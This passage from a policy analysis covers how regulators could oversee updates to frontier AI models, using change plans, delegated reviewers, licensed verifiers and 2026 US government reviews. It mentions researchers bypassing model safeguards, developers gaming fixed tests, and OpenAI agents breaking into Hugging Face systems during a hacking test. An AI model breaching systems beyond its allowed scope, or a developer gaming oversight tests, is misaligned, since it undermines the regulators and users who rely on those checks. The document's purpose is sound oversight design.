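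A company that tested only on the new hospital's patients would have recorded a clear improvement. This supports the FDA's rule that companies compare each new version with the original device, but only if the comparison includes the original patients.

Companies have been slow to adopt change plans. In each of three counts, at least five in six AI devices had none. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, or about 5%. The other two counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices for 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found 30 among 295 clearances for 2025. Together they found 58 plans in two years, more than the 43 Eglovitch reports for three,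 so the researchers must have counted differently.

The study that produced the count of 43 could not identify the barriers. One may be that a plan saves device makers little work. In Wu and colleagues' data, a typical update came 17 months after the previous authorisation, so a plan might replace only one or two submissions. But companies may have updated rarely because each submission was so much trouble.

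Frontier developers would have more to gain from change plans. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts updates to model weights at nearly one a week, and uses this to argue against regulating individual models. Change plans weaken that argument, because if every weekly update fitted the plan, a developer would need one approval instead of 26 for six months of changes.

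### Change protocols for medicines

Drug companies have a similar arrangement under ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), known as Q12. The ICH is an international body that writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies. Q12 covers changes in manufacturing and quality control and has two tools that an AI law could borrow.

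The first is a list of "established conditions", the details in an application that are legally binding because the quality of the drug depends on them. A company must file with the regulator to change any of these, but it can change the supporting information in the rest of the application under its own quality system. In an AI approval, the binding conditions might include the weights, the classifiers and the list of tools. A company that made a model run faster with the same weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, would probably not need to file.

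The less a manufacturer understands its process, the more of its settings it must keep fixed. One that can monitor every relevant property of its product may be bound mainly by limits on those properties. By that logic, an AI developer, whose understanding of training is limited, would have to keep most of its training recipe fixed, including the data, and could hardly update its model. Limits on the model's results are the only practical choice, and they depend on good tests.

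The second tool is the change management protocol. The regulator first approves a document describing a future change, the studies the company will do and the results it must achieve. Later, the company does the studies and sends in the results. If they meet the agreed standard, the change gets a faster or lighter review than it otherwise would, and sometimes the company only has to notify the regulator. A company can write a protocol for repeated use.

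The agreed treatment lapses if new information shows that the change is riskier than the company first thought. Q12 also excludes any change that would need new clinical or safety studies to evaluate. AI developers have no laboratory measurement that could replace such studies, so a strict version of this rule for AI would exclude most fine-tunes. The device plans are a better guide here because the company tests the performance of the changed product itself.

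Unlike a drug company, a device maker with an approved change plan does not have to send the FDA its results for each change. An AI regulator should probably ask for them, since sending test scores would take a developer almost no effort and would give officials a running record of how the model was changing.

### Proposals for general-purpose models

Nobody appears to have published a full change plan for a general-purpose model. The closest proposal comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which recommends that developers document "planned and foreseeable modifications" but does not set pass marks or let developers skip a later review.

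The EU's AI Act has a related exception for high-risk systems, such as medical AI. These normally need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not if the provider defined the change at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might try to cover a year of retraining with the phrase "periodic performance improvements".

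British officials have tried the idea on a tool that summarises patient records for clinicians using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. NHS England used the tool to explore how regulation could allow faster updates, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, describes a February 2026 workshop where experts discussed the tool. UK law does not yet formally provide for change plans, and the participants disagreed about how much a plan should cover. They agreed that several minor updates can together alter a device's risks, and that regulators need a way to track this.

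### An illustrative plan for a frontier model

The following hypothetical plan covers an API-served model that a regulator approved on 1 March. At that point, the model complied with about 2% of dangerous requests and solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The version approved on 1 March, stored in working order with its system prompt, classifiers and tools |
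| Permitted changes | Fine-tunes of up to 10²⁴ operations each, to repair safeguards or improve coding, writing or translation; extra or stricter classifiers; tools that only look up information in named databases |
| Changes outside the plan | A new base model; removing a classifier; tools that can act on websites or run programs; publishing the weights |
| Limit on dangerous requests | With safeguards on, the model complies with at most 200 of 5,000 (about 100 at approval) |
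| Limit on hacking | With refusals bypassed, the model solves at most 900 of 2,000 tasks (800 at approval) |
| Test material | The regulator draws new requests and tasks for each update and keeps them from the developer until testing |
| Records | The developer sends the regulator results for every version it tested, including failures, by the day of release |
| Expiry | 1 September |
| Events that end permission early | A concealed test failure; a serious incident traced to an update; evidence that the tests miss a serious danger |

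A real plan would need more limits, at least for biological and chemical weapons. The developer would also test each version against the previous one, as device makers do, to help identify which update caused a problem.

The permission expires after six months because the tests and the regulator's knowledge of the model go out of date. When it expires or ends early, the developer can keep selling the current version unless the regulator orders otherwise, but needs approval for further changes. The law would still need an emergency route for safety repairs.

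### The four test updates under the plan

Update A, the safety repair, is a permitted change. The developer fine-tunes the model, runs the tests and can release the repair the same day. If the repaired model fails a test, the developer can't release it under the plan but can add a stricter classifier to block the dangerous phrasing while it tries again.

Update B improves coding, which the plan also permits if the retraining uses no more than 10²⁴ operations. If the new version solves 1,040 of the hacking tasks, it exceeds the limit of 900, and the developer must apply for approval in the usual way. The hacking test applies to every fine-tune, so the developer can't miss the problem by testing only coding. But a version that solved 890 tasks would be released without review, even though it was probably better at hacking than the approved one.

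Update C falls outside the plan because it adds a browser, which lets the model act on websites. A protocol like those for medicines would suit it better. A developer usually knows months ahead that it wants to add a browser, so it could agree on the tests with the regulator while engineers were still building the feature. The regulator would then need to check only the results before release, perhaps within ten days.

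The fine-tunes in Update D pass at first. If each raises compliance with dangerous requests by half a percentage point, the expected count of compliant responses rises from 100 to 200 by the fourth fine-tune and 225 by the fifth. The fourth has about an even chance of passing, and the fifth only about 5%. The drift would trigger a review within about two months, after four or five fine-tunes instead of thirty. To continue under the plan, the developer would have to restore the lost refusals.

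### Side effects the tests don't measure

Under a change plan, the regulator doesn't get to review an update before release, and fine-tuning can have unexpected effects. In the pneumothorax experiment, the researchers knew where to look for damage because the model had one task and three groups of patients. Betley and colleagues found hostile answers after training a model on insecure code, but only because they asked it questions unrelated to programming.

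Approving each update separately might also miss such effects if the regulator relied on the same tests. An experienced official might notice something odd that no pass mark covered, but for small fine-tunes that benefit seems too slight to justify delaying all of them. The delay is justified for a large retraining or a powerful new tool, so a plan approved in advance should exclude such changes.

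Developers can also limit the harm from effects they failed to predict by releasing each update to a small share of users first, watching for problems and keeping the old version ready. Participants at the MHRA workshop thought a company should not use a change plan for any change it cannot adequately monitor. Published weights would fail that condition because the developer can't see how people use their copies. Monitoring can also miss problems, as when the users who tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o before its full release seemed to like it.

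### Training to pass the tests

Fixed pass marks give a developer a reason to train for the tests. It might use training examples that resemble them, so that the model refuses the kinds of requests found in the tests and little else. The FDA recommends that device makers keep test data separate from training data and generally collect it at different sites. The illustrative plan goes further by having the regulator choose the test material, but a developer would still learn the general style of the questions after a few rounds.

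A developer could also keep trying until a version passed by chance. The fifth fine-tune in Update D has a 5% chance of passing on any one set of requests. If the developer made trivial variations and tested each on a new set, it would have a better than even chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts. Under the FDA's guidance, a device maker may repeat a failed test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. An AI regulator could copy this rule and count near-identical versions as one. Because the developer must report its failures, officials would also see any that came before a pass.

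Better tests will appear before the plan expires. Q12 normally lets a drug company replace a test after notifying the regulator if the new one is at least as good at detecting problems, while larger changes to a protocol may need approval. An AI plan could similarly let the regulator introduce harder tests, as long as the developer also ran them on the stored baseline.

### A product with no single intended use

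The FDA's plans cover only changes that keep a device within its intended use. A retrained lung scanner must still examine lungs, but customers use a frontier model for tasks as different as tax advice and writing software. This is partly why the AI Now Institute (2024) doubts that FDA-style review suits base models. Participants at the MHRA workshop saw a milder version of this problem in medical devices. If a company describes the intended use very broadly, officials may not notice when the product starts doing something different.

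A plan for a frontier model could base its limits on the model's dangers instead of its uses, as the illustrative plan does. The regulator can decide how much hacking ability is too much without listing everything customers do with the model. This approach works for a few severe risks that evaluators can measure, which are also the main concern of most licensing proposals. These limits would not show whether an update had made the model worse at reading X-ray reports or advising on benefits claims.

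Regulators of particular uses would have to deal with those effects, and they would need to know when the base model had changed. The workshop participants worried that the model underlying a medical product might change without the device maker being able to tell. A frontier developer's plan could require it to announce each update to business customers and keep the previous version available for a few months, so that a hospital supplier, for example, could test its own product before switching. After a safety repair, however, the previous version would still have the known flaw, so the developer might have to offer it only to customers whose products didn't expose that flaw to the public.

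## Approval decisions delegated to developers or licensed reviewers

A change plan works for updates that the regulator can describe in advance. Other updates need judgement, and a regulator without enough staff to judge them all may delegate some of the decisions. In US aviation, many of the people who make these delegated decisions work for the manufacturer whose designs they check. The alternative is to license outside reviewers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would do that for AI, although its reviewers would assess a developer's safety practices rather than approve models.

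### How the FAA delegates approval

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which dates from a 2005 rule, the FAA lets a company set up a unit that acts on the agency's behalf. The unit's members are company employees, but they represent the FAA when they check whether a design meets the safety requirements.

A company that wants this authority must show that it has suitable facilities, qualified staff and experience of the FAA's procedures. It also writes a manual, which the FAA must approve. The manual describes the unit's functions and their limits, the qualifications for each post, how the company appoints and trains the unit's members, and how it audits the unit. The company must give members enough authority to do the work and keep their other duties from interfering with it.

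The FAA itself makes the decisions that set or relax the requirements. It issues the type certificate for a new design, grants exemptions, writes special conditions for unusual features, and decides whether a design that misses a requirement is equally safe in some other way. For each project, it also chooses which checks to do itself and leaves the rest to the unit.

The FAA can inspect a delegated company's facilities and records at any time, and can take back any function it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of that job, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

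### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to an existing design. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The first version of MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It needed two signals, a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests showed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty sensor could then trigger the software repeatedly for as long as the false reading lasted.

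The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

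Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about a worrying test result and did not tell the agency, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020. In the 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. The report also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

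Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Delegation was only part of the cause, because some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful but the agency didn't reassess it. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and it recommended improving delegation rather than ending it. But that process had let officials rely on an assessment of a much weaker version of MCAS than the one airlines received.

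An AI update could also grow after it has been classified. A team might get a small coding fine-tune classified as minor, then add more training data and a tool for running programs. Each addition might look reasonable to the engineers who approved it, while the regulator's file still described the original fine-tune.

### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that manoeuvre the aircraft without the pilot's direct input, and about later changes to them. The FAA may not delegate the checks on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

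The Act also protects unit members by requiring the FAA to approve each new member, letting members speak directly to FAA advisers, and penalizing company supervisors who harass members or interfere with their work.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that a reorganisation of Boeing's unit had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when the company decides unit members' pay and job security.

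### A delegated unit at an AI developer

Delegation is easier to defend when the regulator has already decided what counts as safe. Under *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, outsiders may eventually help check whether a developer complies with its published safety framework, but judging whether that framework is adequate always remains the government's job.

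Under the same division, a licensed developer's unit could decide whether an update had passed the regulator's tests, but not which tests mattered or how much risk was acceptable. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Decision | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying an update | Unit | The regulator receives the classification before release and can change it |
| Repairs to safeguards, stricter classifiers | Unit | The whole system passes the regulator's tests |
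| Point releases with no significant rise in dangerous abilities | Unit | The unit compares them with the version the regulator last reviewed |
| Point releases with a significant rise | Regulator | The unit prepares the evidence |
| The first use of a new kind of tool | Regulator | The unit can approve later uses within agreed limits |
| Removing safeguards or publishing weights | Regulator | No delegation |
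| Tests, pass marks, exemptions and the comparison version | Regulator | No delegation |

Two further rules would address the failure in the MCAS case. First, each classification would state the limits of what the update could do, including its tools and the highest test scores the developer expected. If the finished version exceeded any limit, the classification would lapse and the unit would have to start again. Second, one named member would be responsible for a single description of the complete update, so that no official had to piece it together from separate filings.

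Many aircraft requirements are precise enough for an engineer to check directly, but AI regulators have few such requirements, which makes approval decisions harder to delegate. Until they have more, a delegated unit should probably start by approving only safety repairs and other narrow changes. The regulator could extend the unit's authority if repeat tests on a random sample of updates confirmed its decisions.

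### Protecting members from commercial pressure

Frontier developers compete closely on release dates, so a unit member who delays a launch may upset the whole company. Formal independence would mean little if the head of the product team set that member's bonus.

The regulator could require the company to get its consent before appointing, dismissing, demoting or reassigning a member. The company could pay members on a fixed scale, with no bonus for meeting a launch date. Shares are a harder problem, because an employee with a large holding may lose money if a release is late. Members could hold their shares in a trust that sells them on a schedule fixed in advance, though this would reduce the conflict of interest without eliminating it.

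If a member refused to approve an update, the company could appeal to the regulator but could not ask another member to sign instead. Members could contact the regulator without telling their managers. A yearly confidential survey like Boeing's would be more useful if the answers went straight to the regulator. The regulator could then withdraw the unit's authority if members reported pressure.

### The four test updates before a delegated unit

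The unit could approve Update A, the safety repair, on the day the tests finished. Urgency matters more here than commercial pressure, because members might be tempted to accept a weak test result to fix a known flaw.

The unit would receive Update B as a coding improvement. The unit's manual would require hacking tests for every point release, and the update would go to the regulator because its scores were higher. A member of the unit would most need protection in this case, because the product team would have strong reason to argue that the rise was too small to matter.

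For Update C, the regulator would examine the first model to use the browser tool, and the unit might then approve the tool for other models. Anthropic made its browser tool available to five models in August 2026. Under this arrangement, the regulator would have reviewed one of them and the unit would have decided on the other four. But the regulator would have needed to review the most capable of the five, since a tool that is safe with a weak model may not be safe with a strong one.

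A unit could miss the combined effect of Update D's thirty fine-tunes if a different member approved each one. Suppose the unit's authority ended once the model complied with dangerous requests three percentage points more often than the version the regulator last reviewed. If each fine-tune added half a point, the sixth would reach the limit and the seventh would go to the regulator, about 12 weeks into the year.

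### Independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use outside organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew it from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September.

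A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods, a plan for keeping them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods become obsolete or whose independence is compromised.

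The bill requires "very large" frontier developers to hire one of these verifiers. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and so be exempt. He would apply the requirement to any company that met either condition.

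The verifier assesses whether the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to identified risks keep catastrophic risk low enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The assessment covers models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The bill refers once to "models verified by the IVO", its abbreviation for a verifier, but no clause requires or allows a verifier to approve a model.

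The verifier must send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The verifier can't impose its recommendations, but it may refer violations of the verification rules to the Attorney General, and it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

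A separate rule applies to all "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The auditor doesn't need a government licence and doesn't have to judge whether the framework itself is good.

### Whether a changed model triggers reassessment

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may order a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a model change does not trigger one automatically. If the verifier decides that a changed model has invalidated its earlier conclusions, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The developer must answer the verifier's requests for information but has no express duty to tell it about each change. A verifier would therefore need to ask for a standing feed of updates and test results.

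As under California's SB 53, the developer must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it is deployed, which would alert the verifier to the bigger changes. But the bill's definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention retraining. It covers a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as a new feature or the publication of weights, that makes a risk assessment necessary. Yet in its rules for calculating a model's training compute, the bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as substantial modifications, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) uses the phrase in that sense too. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, which could settle whether retraining counts.

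Update C fits this definition best, because a browser is a new feature that calls for a risk assessment. Update B might instead count as a new model. Either way, the developer could publish its report and release the update on the same day.

Suppose the developer released Update B on 1 March, and the verifier concluded on 10 March that its safeguards were no longer adequate. The supplemental report would be due by 17 March, the developer's response by 24 March and the verifier's opinion on that response by 31 March. The developer would have until 7 April to send both to the Under Secretary. The model could stay on sale throughout unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

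Such an order can suspend a model or restrict particular uses, so it could disconnect a model's browser but leave its text service running. Unless the order states otherwise, it also covers versions made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model. This closes a gap in S. 5616, under which a developer might have evaded a prohibition by slightly fine-tuning the model. The order also covers repaired versions, but it must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must answer an application to lift it within 14 days.

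The developer could release the safety repair in Update A immediately. In Update D, the verifier might not examine any of the fine-tunes individually, but it could find that the developer's framework compared each version only with the one before. If the developer accepted a recommendation to compare them all with a fixed earlier version, that would improve the assessment of every later update. This is the main advantage of assessing practices instead of models, provided that the developer follows its framework.

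### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The FRONTIER Act requires a very large developer to "retain" a verifier and lets it choose among licensed ones. The bill has no express clause on who pays, but the developer presumably would. Its rules for the yearly compliance auditor are clearer. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the results. For verifiers, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, and it would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent in practice.

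A reviewer has reason to write a favourable report if the developer can hire someone else next year, even if the developer offers no bonus for one. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, shows how much this can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and arranged repeat measurements to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

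ARI proposes similar safeguards. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and rules would limit staff moves between verifiers and the companies they examine. The government would do all the examinations at first, because ARI believes there is no healthy market of verifiers yet. If such a market developed, each company would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

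| | Aviation unit | FRONTIER Act verifier | ARI verifiers, final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Company, with FAA approval of new members | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer chooses one, government the other |
| Who pays | Company | Developer, by implication | Developers, through a regulator's fund |
| What it judges | Whether a design meets FAA requirements | Whether safety practices are adequate | Whether the developer follows its framework |
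| Can it hold up a product? | Yes, by withholding a finding | No | No |

ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. If the limit were 20%, a verifier with no other business would need at least five clients, and there may not be five very large developers. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, but a loose limit would leave verifiers dependent on one or two companies.

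Proposals also disagree about liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one failure could bankrupt them. ARI would allow limited protection while the government was examining the same risks itself, but not once safety depended on the verifier's work. ARI's rule seems better, because immunity removes one of the few financial reasons for a verifier to be stricter than its client would like.

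### Regulatory markets

The idea of competing private reviewers comes partly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. As King recounts, they proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licences of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

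Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have more power than the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act because they would write and enforce detailed rules. One regulator could require approval for every retrained model, while another might monitor models after release. The government wouldn't need its own definition of a material update, but it would need to know whether each method worked.

Supporters argue that legislators can't write technical rules fast enough. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements.

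King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer that launches a model every month may care more about speed than thoroughness, and a verifier that keeps finding problems will seem slow. Hadfield and Clark recognised that companies might shop for lenient regulators and relied on the government to police the market.

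The government would find it hard to judge verifiers by their clients' records on catastrophic risks, because there would be too few outcomes to measure. Suppose a careless verifier's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one's had a 0.5% chance. After five years, the careless verifier would still have a clean record about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the careful one, so an official comparing their records would usually see no difference.

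Officials would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled regulatory markets mathematically and warned against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to the level of scrutiny and leave regulators little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have detected.

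The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules partly follow that logic. A verifier loses its licence if the models it has covered prove inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to act. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, without waiting for an accident. After a major update, this could mean hiring a second verifier to examine the same safeguards, though the bill lets the Under Secretary decide how often to do so.

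## Pre-release review as practised in the United States and China

Congress has not passed a law on approving frontier models, so US officials have reviewed them through an executive order, export controls and informal requests. China's binding rules require a company to assess a public chatbot and file it with the internet regulator before launch. These rules also cover changed services, though vaguely, while the US order has no rule for them.

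### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

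Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies that build on these models to check how the access period might affect their own timetables.

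The order leaves open whether a retrained version of a covered model is covered too. If the NSA scores each version separately, a developer can't know in advance whether a new version will be covered, because the benchmarks are classified and officials share results only "as appropriate". If coverage passes automatically to later versions, even a small safety fix falls within the framework. The benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so an update that made a model better at designing biological weapons would not make it a covered model.

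OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. To give the government 30 days with the model before launch, OpenAI would have had to hand it over by 30 August, more than three weeks before the launch of GPT-6 Sol.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed. Anthropic says the two are the same model with different safeguards.

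On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department put export controls on both after the report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. This also cut off people who used Fable 5 to defend computer systems, as Stokel-Walker (2026) discussed in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

Access returned about 19 days later. The White House had cleared both models after a cyber review, according to Ticong (2026) in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*. Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked the researchers' technique "in over 99% of cases", Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

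This is the clearest public case of the US government reviewing a changed model. The reported change was to the safeguards, so a rule about weights would not have covered it. The case resembles Update A, the safety repair, except that the public could not use the faulty version while officials examined the new one.

Even if the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. Anthropic might notice and ban such a user. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, and a regulator would want to know how the classifier performed against others and whether Anthropic could later loosen it without another review. If the clearance came with conditions on later changes, they do not appear to be public.

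### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the export controls. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. The request delayed general access by 13 days. OpenAI did not publicly explain at the time what officials wanted to examine or whether the model changed during the delay.

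The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry partners the next day but did not publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers point releases, new tools or changes to safeguards.

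### The charge of de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that Congress never authorised. It contends that the administration was setting the standards, choosing who got early access and deciding when companies could launch. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional. Secret rules could also let a president hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's.

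The administration says that companies cooperate voluntarily. The order describes a policy of working with the private sector and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarised the security case for the order, which is that advanced models can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help.

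The bar on licensing limits only how officials may read one section of the order, and does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws. Another clause expressly preserves those powers, and under a third, the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls without contradicting the order's wording, even though the effect on Anthropic was much like losing a licence.

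The charge fits the events of June and July well. Two leading developers could not offer their newest models to the general public until the government was satisfied. The arrangement also lacked the protections that a licensing law normally provides, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to pair that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

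It is harder to judge whether the practice continued, because later releases left much less public evidence of government involvement.

### Reviews of later versions

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra too, but presented the delay as its own decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. It then held back parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening safeguards. It concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, a capability at the "Critical" level in its safety policy.

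OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised wider access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rollout resembles the staged release of GPT-5.6, but neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions a US government review or request. A staged release is therefore poor evidence that officials asked for one.

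Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, are close to a real example of Update B, the point release that is better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working attack in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also loosened one safeguard, so Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still blocks such searches in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers attackers more likely to benefit.

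The same document shows that a review's findings can depend on which configuration the reviewer tests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. Both versions scored about 99.5% in Anthropic's own app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, so an official who tested only the app would have seen no decline.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It names three private organisations that tried to defeat Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards: Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the work. It is not clear whether the NSA also examined Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had increased the model's hacking ability and changed its safeguards less than three months after the export controls.

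In October OpenAI documented two updates differently. It published a separate safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for new versions of two models that kept their old names, but only an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, which had a new name. Both documents cover attempts to bypass safeguards, among other topics. OpenAI was in effect classifying its own updates, much as drug companies classify changes to their products, but no regulator could correct its classification.

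### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) calls them upgrades and reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Under an approval tied to a specific group of users, like the one the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024, a substantial expansion of that group could require a new permit even if the model stayed the same.

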